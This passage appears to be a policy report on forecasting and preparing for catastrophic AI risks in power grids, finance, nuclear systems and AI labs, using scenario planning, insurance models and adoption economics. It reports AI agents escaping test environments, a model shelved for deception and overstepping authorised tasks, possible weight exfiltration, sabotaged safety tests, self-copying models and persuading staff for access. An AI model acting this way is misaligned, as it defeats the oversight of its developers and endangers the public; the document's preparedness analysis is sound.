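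The harm from a blackout depends heavily on how long it lasts. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but crews restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. A winter storm in Texas in 2021 did much more damage because millions of homes lost power for days in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the direct and indirect losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. An AI failure that caused a similar blackout could therefore approach or exceed the $100 billion threshold. Physical damage would be worse still, since a large transformer can take two years or more to replace.

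The most important deployment choices are whether AI can send commands and whether staff can still run the system without it. The second is easy to neglect. If a company cuts its control-room staff after five good years with AI, it may still have a manual backup but no one who remembers how to use it.

Attackers increasingly use AI as well. Bessent mentioned that people were using Chinese models in cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency considered them faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports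 of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the exact number is unknown.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is good evidence that attempts have increased, but weaker evidence about the chance of a long blackout, because an attacker who breaks into a utility's office computers still has to reach the control system and do damage that crews can't quickly repair. Multiplying the old risk of a catastrophic blackout by eight, to match the Japanese figures, would assume that the new attackers are as skilled as the old ones.

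Forecasters have better evidence about infrastructure failures than about nuclear war. Engineers know how power networks fail, and utilities have detailed records of outages and can test AI on a simulated network before connecting it to a real one. The main gap is in data on attacks and shared software, which companies often keep private.

### AI research inside laboratories

An AI company can put a system to work without selling it to anyone. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests algorithms, in May 2025. By then Google had been using a scheduling method devised by AlphaEvolve in its data centres for over a year, and the method had recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve had also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve first affected the outside world through Google's own computers and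 products.

Some of the code that AI writes for these companies trains and tests later models. An agent doing this work may be able to reach the parameters of unreleased models, huge amounts of computing power and the software that monitors other agents. Even with few users, it could copy a model's parameters to an outside computer, weaken a safety test, or introduce a flaw into a successor that the company later sells to the public.

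The last of these could happen without anyone intending harm. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. A laboratory that trains new models on the output of closely related older ones could therefore pass on an unwanted trait that nobody would find by reading the data.

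Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger could be a system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction, which could still happen even if developers solved the problem of unintended goals. They also warn that an advanced system could persuade an employee to give it more access, so a company can't assume its original limits on access will hold.

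For this reason, the most important choice inside a laboratory is probably whether to let an AI system change how AI is trained, tested or monitored without a person's approval. Approval gives little protection if the reviewer relies on the system's own summary, as the earlier evidence on coding agents shows. An independent team should be able to read the full record and stop the work. Companies will be reluctant to slow the AI systems that do their fastest research, particularly when competitors are close behind.

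AI research has fewer outside barriers than finance or electricity, where regulators have had decades to develop them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report serious incidents, including loss of control, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives officials some information about systems the public can't see, but officials still depend on the companies' own assessments.

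Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of losing control of AI. Stix and colleagues don't give a figure, though they argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. That conclusion is of limited use to a forecaster because it has no date. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one such event would take almost 700 years to reach 50%, while at 5% a year it would take less than 14. Incidents such as OpenAI's agents escaping a test environment show that some of the steps toward loss of control are possible, but not how often the remaining steps would follow.

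### The domains compared

The table separates nuclear systems from other military AI because the two differ greatly in reach and in how well governments have protected them. It also shows why one rule for all "high-stakes" AI would be hard to write. Market halts, for example, work because prices can recover the next day, but a similar pause would not help once model parameters have been stolen.

| Domain | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Existing safeguards | Quality of evidence |
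|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Potentially global | Minutes | None after a launch | Human launch authority, separate sensors, some fail-safe reviews | Poor: known false alarms, but no nuclear war between armed rivals |
| Other military AI | Usually regional, wider if a war escalates | Seconds to days | Deaths are permanent, but leaders can stop escalation | Human approval of varying quality, vague agreements | Poor: much is secret and wargames are artificial |
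| Finance | Global through markets and suppliers | Seconds for trading, years for bad loans | Often good for trades, poor for failed banks and lost jobs | Trading halts, cancelled trades, central bank lending | Fair: long record of crashes, little data on shared models |
| Power and water | Usually regional, wider with shared software | Seconds to hours | Hours if equipment survives, years if it doesn't | Manual control, separate networks, safety equipment | Fair: good outage records, incomplete data on attacks |
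| AI research | Potentially global through later models or stolen parameters | Minutes for a theft, months for a hidden flaw | Good if staff catch a flaw before release, none for stolen parameters | Company controls, limited reporting to governments | Very poor: a few incidents and laboratory experiments |

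## Building and testing scenarios

Forecasters have their poorest evidence on nuclear escalation and AI research, but governments have to prepare for trouble in both. A scenario lets them start preparing without agreeing on a probability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, imagine an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally make the cloud company shut the model down. The answers don't depend on whether the chance of such an escape is 0.1% or 10%.

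Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The researchers want governments to use AI forecasts mainly to choose which futures to plan for. But governments still need probabilities to decide whether such preparations should take priority over repairing flood defences.

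### One scenario from start to finish

In this invented example, a central bank must decide whether banks may let AI agents block suspicious payments without asking a person. Starting from that decision keeps the work manageable, because the team can ignore anything that wouldn't affect it.

The team next lists the factors that could shape the outcome, including how many banks use the same AI model, whether staff approve each block, how often the supplier updates the model, how quickly a bank could go back to checking by hand, and whether criminals could provoke false alarms. The team then picks the two factors that seem most important and most uncertain, and combines them into four cases.

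| | Staff approve each block | Agents block payments alone |
|---|---|---|
| Banks use different models | Staff at one bank fall behind, and its payments go out hours late | One bank freezes its customers' money for a day |
| Most banks use the same model | Staff at many banks accept the same bad advice | Most large banks stop paying at once |

The central bank already has plans for trouble at a single bank, so the team turns the bottom-right case into a causal chain:

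1. On a Thursday night, a supplier updates the fraud model that nine of the country's twelve largest banks use.
2. Friday is payday. The agents mistake the surge of wages for fraud and block 400,000 payments.
3. Banks that are waiting for money hold back their own payments, which spreads the shortage to the three banks that don't use the model.
4. The nine banks have enough staff to release 20,000 payments a day, so clearing the backlog would take 20 days.
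5. By Monday, employers have missed wages, and people are queuing to withdraw cash from healthy banks.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, collect the usual criteria for a good scenario. It must be plausible, meaning only that it could happen. It must also be internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure, so that planners don't end up with several versions of the same crisis.

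In the payments story, the backlog would never build up if the banks could restore the old version of the model within an hour. To make the story consistent, the team has to explain why the banks can't do this, perhaps because the supplier has already switched the old version off.

The team then names warning signs that would appear early enough to act on. Good signs are the share of large payments that the most common model screens and the number of banks that have gone a full day without it in the past year. "Growing reliance on AI" is a poor sign because nobody could say when it had happened. The central bank might commit to reconsidering the rule if the most common model's share passes 50%. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for AI progress in general, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

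Finally, people who had no part in writing the scenario look for flaws in it. A payments engineer objects that banks try each update on 1% of payments first and would see the fault there. The team can drop the scenario or repair it, for instance by assuming that the trial ran midweek, when hardly anyone gets paid. The repair makes the scenario harder to criticize but less likely, since one more thing has to go wrong. It also suggests an easy precaution, testing updates on payday traffic.

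### Four ways to find cases

The payments team used two axes, a common method in scenario workshops. The method is quick, and a busy official can easily take in all four cases. But the table omits criminals who deliberately provoke false alarms, because the team didn't include that factor on either axis. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that a workshop usually produces only three to five stories, and that the experts in the room tend to favour futures that feel familiar.

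Mengesha and colleagues combine factors more systematically. They chose four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they fixed three yes-or-no axes in advance, which gives 2³, or eight, combinations to fill. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people hold the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves its actions. The examples in this table are invented:

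| Intended? | Who has the capability? | Does a person approve? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few | No | A state's agents break into power companies and pick their own targets |
| Yes | Few | Yes | Intelligence officers approve each step of an attack on a payment network |
| Yes | Many | No | Criminals release cheap agents that extort hospitals day and night |
| Yes | Many | Yes | Thousands of amateurs use an open-weight model to plan break-ins |
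| No | Few | No | A model under test escapes and disables a cloud provider |
| No | Few | Yes | An engineer approves a laboratory's faulty fix to widely used software |
| No | Many | No | Companies' defensive agents mistake one another for attackers and cut connections |
| No | Many | Yes | Staff at thousands of firms accept the same flawed AI-written update |

Four of these cases need no attacker, so a team that began by listing enemies could easily have missed them. Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and when several fit the same combination, they prefer the more severe. Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but they count 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations apparently have none.

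They then asked what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario, such as cutting off a deployed model. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 such capabilities. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Scenarios within a class differed about as much as the classes did from one another, which suggests that planning for "a cyberattack" in general would miss a lot. The team did the ratings itself, with at most two ratings per capability, and considers the results tentative.

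A grid gives each case only a few lines. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote one long story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds superhuman AI. In one ending, the race between developers continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, developers slow down and keep control of AI, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power. They worked through the story a few months of plot at a time, asking what would follow from the last period, then scrapped the whole draft and started again. This method makes it hard to skip awkward questions, such as what a government would do if it learned that a company's AI had deceived its developers.

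The detail in AI 2027 also let the AI Futures Project check its own scenario against events, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). In the scenario, AI scored 85% on a well-known software test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, the measured quantities moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

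The fourth method is a tabletop exercise, in which people play governments, companies or attackers and respond to one another's moves. This can produce a story that no single writer would have come up with. About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and having a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. RAND published that result in 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. An exercise also yields only one outcome from one group of players, which isn't enough to estimate how often that outcome would occur.

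### How the "AI 2027" forecasts changed

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for the events it describes, but their median dates were later. They moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead writer, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

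Forecasts changed greatly on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

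The forecasters' main new evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the models' combined test score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI itself now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. The pace due to AI is then 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the historical rate. On this measure, reality is five months ahead of the story. In August, the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

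The 80% figure is uncertain, and METR's public report omits the evidence for its view that computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. But the new forecast doesn't depend on that figure alone. Several simple extrapolations that leave out any further speed-up from automation still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

These swings are a good reason to tie preparations to a scenario's events rather than its dates. A government that planned around the dates would have relaxed in February, when progress seemed to be running at 65% of the scenario's pace, and had to rush in November. If it had prepared for events such as the theft of a leading model, its tasks would have stayed the same and only the deadline would have changed.

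### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to write catastrophe scenarios continually and attach numbers to them, a process they call "dark speculation". One team invents the catastrophes, and separate underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, judge them. Each round has the same steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
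3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for any catastrophes that really happen.
4. The agency combines the figures into a new estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then starts on another story.

Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and if the event later happens, it joins the observed group. The American terrorism insurance programme already does part of this when it asks insurers to estimate the losses from a bomb in Atlanta. In dark speculation, insurers would also estimate how likely the event is.

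The stories need to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on New York subway trains, which 5,000 people ride before the system shuts down. An AI company could have noticed the requests, or security agencies could have checked laboratories for the ingredients. Underwriters can estimate the expected loss with and without such a measure. Suppose they estimate that the payments crisis has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion, which gives an expected loss of $80 million a year. If every bank had to be able to work for a week without the model, the cost might fall to $2 billion and the expected loss to $8 million, making the requirement worth $72 million a year.

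The mathematics builds on the insurance model described earlier, in which the total loss X(t) is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe so far. If catastrophes of one kind arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. Dark speculation adds up the kinds that people have observed and the kinds they have only imagined:

expected yearly loss = Σ λξ (observed) + Σ λξ (imagined)

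An analyst who relies on history may still pick up a share π of the imagined risk from news or conversation. The analyst's estimate is then too low by (1 − π) × Σ λξ, summed over the imagined kinds of catastrophe. Suppose observed catastrophes imply $200 million a year and imagined ones add $300 million. With π = 0.2, the analyst estimates $260 million instead of $500 million. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. Speculating gives the greatest advantage in the early rounds, before other analysts catch up.

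This result is weaker than it looks, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the estimate of the underwriters who speculated, not against the true risk. If the imagined catastrophes really add $300 million and the underwriters estimate $700 million, including their estimate produces an error of $400 million, while leaving the catastrophes out produces an error of only $300 million.

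The model assumes that underwriters' mistakes about the size of losses cancel out on average. It also assumes that nobody forgets a scenario, that catastrophes arrive independently at a steady rate, and that the average loss is finite. But the power laws that fit cyber losses have no finite average unless someone imposes a maximum loss. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new flaw, and that damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets.

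Keeping writers and underwriters apart is still a good idea, because a writer has to make a catastrophe convincing, while an underwriter can say it will almost certainly never happen. In the model, this separation limits exaggerated fears if underwriters make smaller errors about larger catastrophes. That assumption may be too optimistic, since insurers have the least experience with the largest events.

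Publishing all scenarios is also risky, because attackers could learn from them and an AI system pursuing its own goals could avoid the ones people had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though outsiders then can't criticise them.

### How scenarios mislead

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break off,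 so the combined scenario can't be more likely.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026) that there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the story, because any one specific goal is unlikely.

Dark speculation has the opposite problem if underwriters do their job properly. A bomb at one street corner at 11:00 on one Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, and a few dozen stories that precise would leave out nearly all the risk of terrorism. Carpenter and colleagues do not specify which details an estimate needs. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the probability of a broad event, such as a shared model stopping payments at several large banks for a day, and use the detailed story only to estimate the cost.

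Teams also tend to write scenarios about what they already fear. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios American emergency planners used in the 2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the country set out to build. Britain, which officially ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, made the narrower mistake of not preparing for people to spread a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Fixing the axes in advance makes such biases easier to see, but the people who choose the axes may bring the same biases to that choice.

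Readers often mistake scenarios for predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes substantial errors in press coverage, including articles implying that the scenario's writers had been confident about 2027. One of them, Scott Alexander, had called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario" at the start, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning he expected events to move more slowly. But the writers were partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because they put a year in the title, called the story their best guess and named predictive accuracy as their goal. Putting a probability next to the title would have helped.

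### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The best-known success of scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell, whose planners developed several scenarios in the early 1970s, including one in which producing countries restricted supply and one in which growth continued without a crisis. When the oil embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through a similar disruption. But this is only one company, and people retell its story because it turned out well, while companies that prepared for the wrong futures get less attention.

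Experiments give some support for using scenarios. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business decisions, reported in 1993 that students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is useful for overconfident people, but wider ranges don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Abdelwahed and colleagues report mixed evidence that scenario planning reduces tunnel vision and anchoring.

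They also tested whether software could produce scenarios that cover real events. Their program, Polyscene, started from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and generated futures of up to five events each. Across these scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually did so by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But the researchers designed the program after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced its rules. In a similar test on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

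Even an accurate scenario helps little if nobody acts on it. In July 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before they had finished the resulting plans, and tens of thousands of people waited days for help.

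## Whether early deployment decisions open a window

A mitigation window is a period in which people understand a risk well enough to act on it and can still reduce it at acceptable cost. In the payments example, the central bank has such a window until most banks rely on AI agents. It can require banks to keep their old safeguards working, which costs far less than rebuilding them after a crisis. People disagree about how often such windows occur with AI. That depends on whether people learn about the dangers before it becomes too hard to change course.

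### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a reason to expect early deployment decisions to open few windows. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is obvious, he argued, change has become slow and expensive.

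Leaded petrol only partly fits the dilemma. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the next year several workers died making the additive, so people knew early that it was poisonous. They didn't know how small doses from exhaust affected children. By the 1970s researchers had much better evidence, but carmakers and refiners had built engines and plants around the additive, and the United States didn't fully ban it in road fuel until 1996. Officials had a window in 1924, when few cars depended on lead and engineers knew of alternatives, but they would have had to act on incomplete evidence.

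Collingridge responded to the dilemma by favouring measures that people can adjust as they learn. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends such measures as the default for new technologies.

Action can also come too early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow AI development, but thinks the pause that some researchers called for in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone. This is a fair point about research on the models themselves, but it doesn't apply to precautions such as screening DNA orders or keeping a power grid's manual controls, which would have been just as useful in 2023.

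### How lock-in happens

Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice has become very hard to reverse. The simplest cause is sunk investment. Suppose a water company can buy either of two control systems for $50 million, and the added safety of one is worth $10 million. Before buying, the company should choose the safer system. If it installs the other, switching later means spending another $50 million for a $10 million gain, so it keeps the worse system even if it regrets the choice.

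Lost skills can quickly have the same effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. But a hospital that switched the AI off might well get worse results than it did before buying it.

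A deployment is harder to reverse when other organisations depend on it. If a bank drops a fraud model, any shops, insurers and other banks that have built their own rules around its scores have to change them too. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change "practically irreversible" when no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it.

Rivalry can prevent companies and armies from reversing an AI deployment even when everyone would prefer to. A company that gives up AI on its own loses customers to competitors that keep it, and an army that gives it up may fear losing a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that even wars between smaller powers could push leaders into early deployments that are hard to reverse, if those leaders believe that moving first will be decisive. They consider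 this one of the most speculative parts of their analysis.

These causes need different remedies. A modular design makes it easier to replace a model, and regular drills without AI preserve people's skills. Neither does much about rivalry. Reducing rivalry usually requires a rule that binds all the competitors.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a use of AI is worth 10 a year for two years, but there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw. The flaw would cause 200 in harm if nobody could stop the system, but only 20 if the operator could stop it after a year. The operator can deploy at once, or spend the first year finding out whether the flaw exists.

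| Choice | System can't be stopped | System can be stopped after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | 10 + 10 − 10% × 200 = 0 | 10 + 90% × 10 − 10% × 20 = 17 |
| Wait a year and learn | 90% × 10 = 9 | 90% × 10 = 9 |

Deploying is better than waiting if the deployment can be stopped, but worse if it is irreversible. The operator could spend up to 8 on making the system stoppable, for instance by keeping the old equipment running, and still do at least as well as by waiting.

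The 9 assumes that a year of testing is certain to reveal the flaw. If the tests would find it with probability *r*, the operator sometimes deploys a flawed system in the second year, gaining 10 and losing 200. The value of waiting is then

9 − 19 × (1 − r)

which is negative when *r* is below about 53%. With tests that poor, it would be better never to deploy an irreversible system at all.

A pilot is a third option. If the operator uses the system for 5% of the work in the first year, it earns 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1, assuming that damage is proportional to use. If the pilot is sure to reveal any flaw that exists, the operator can expect another 9 in the second year, for a total of about 8.5. That is slightly worse than waiting if laboratory tests are perfect, and far better if they would find nothing.

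*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses the same three options for companies. Tewari, who works for an investment firm, finds that a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster AI progress can also be a reason to put off full deployment, because a company that commits now may capture only part of the later improvement. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, so companies can have a commercial reason to keep their options open even if they don't care about safety.

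### Gradual adoption under uncertain damage

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and a sector that is using it when the disaster strikes may be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely.

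In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if so (5%), and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back (50%). At the start, μ × λ × η is 0.5% a year. That sounds negligible, but the loss includes all future damage and lost output. Even for the least dangerous sectors it equals 50 years of ordinary output, so at first the technology would have to raise their output by more than 25% to be worth the risk.

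Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Their formula gives these shares of the economy along the way:

| Years since the start | Improvement of 2.6% a year | Improvement of 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly when the possible damage is large, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. More of such a technology's value also lies in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little compared with being stuck with the damage. When the possible damage is small, faster improvement leads to faster adoption.

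These results run to decades largely because the model assumes a disaster would take 20 years to appear. If the average were two years, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years at the slower rate of improvement. So the model gives a good reason to adopt in stages, but a government can't use it to decide how long each stage should last.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that harms society can be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media. A government could tax risky uses, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. For example, it might allow AI in offices years before allowing it to control power stations.

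### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

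Learning from deployment can justify a use that has an expected loss in its first year. Suppose a use brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 40% chance of causing 30 of damage a year. The expected result of the first year is 10 − 12, a loss of 2. If full deployment reveals within that year whether the use causes the damage, and the government can withdraw the system if it does, the second year is worth 60% × 10, or 6. The expected gain over two years is then 4, while waiting would reveal nothing about the damage. If the government can't withdraw the system, the expected loss over two years is 4.

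Partial adoption can be best when adoption is irreversible but harm is less likely. With a 30% chance of harm and the other numbers unchanged, the best choice under Gans's assumptions is to use AI in about 58% of possible cases in the first year, then expand if no harm appears. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

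Which model fits better depends on the harm. Researchers can study whether a chatbot helps novices make a virus in a controlled trial, so they don't need to release it to find out. They are much less likely to be able to predict in a laboratory how ten years of AI tutoring will affect children. Correlated failures are the hardest case, because a pilot at one bank can't show what happens when nine banks run the same model, and by the time there is evidence, the banks already depend on it. Simulations help a little, but it is safer to limit how many institutions share a model before anyone has seen it fail.

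*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends that the regulator cap how much a technology can scale up in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. It proves that this gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what a company is learning privately. A company can still scale up more slowly than the cap if it sees bad news, but can't exceed it after good news. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure a technology's scale and enforce the cap, which is easier for data centres than for copies of an open-weight model.

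### What staged releases have achieved

AI companies already release some models in stages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This is meant to give defenders the model's full abilities before attackers have anything similar.

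Governments can also impose a delay. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. The withdrawal shows that deployment is still reversible while a company runs the model on its own computers. Withdrawing Anthropic's models would have been much more disruptive if hospitals and banks had relied on them for years, and impossible if the company had published the models' parameters.

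OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, and it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. This is encouraging, but outsiders can't compare the two models because GPT-6.1 was never released, and GPT-6.2 might have been better even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1.

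These delays lasted weeks, or perhaps a few months, and their value depends on how soon others catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up, presumably because it moves more slowly. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the national lead is also a rough guide to when a restricted ability will become available to everyone. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is old and relies on published test scores, which can miss weaknesses in real use.

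Rivals can catch up faster by training their own models on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. A restricted release may therefore lengthen their lag as well as keep the model from attackers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a related argument for slowing development in the United States, which is that Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on.

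### Patching before attackers catch up

A lead of a few months is useful only if defenders can fix flaws in that time. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of their serious known flaws after a fix became available, and that about 8% remained open after a year. An eight-month lead would therefore let defenders repair most of the flaws that a restricted model finds, while a three-month lead would leave many open. Defenders would also lose part of the lead waiting for someone to write the fixes.

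Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. The attack came 59 days later and still hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 tested the same process with AI on both sides. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers reported two critical flaws after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their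 sites.

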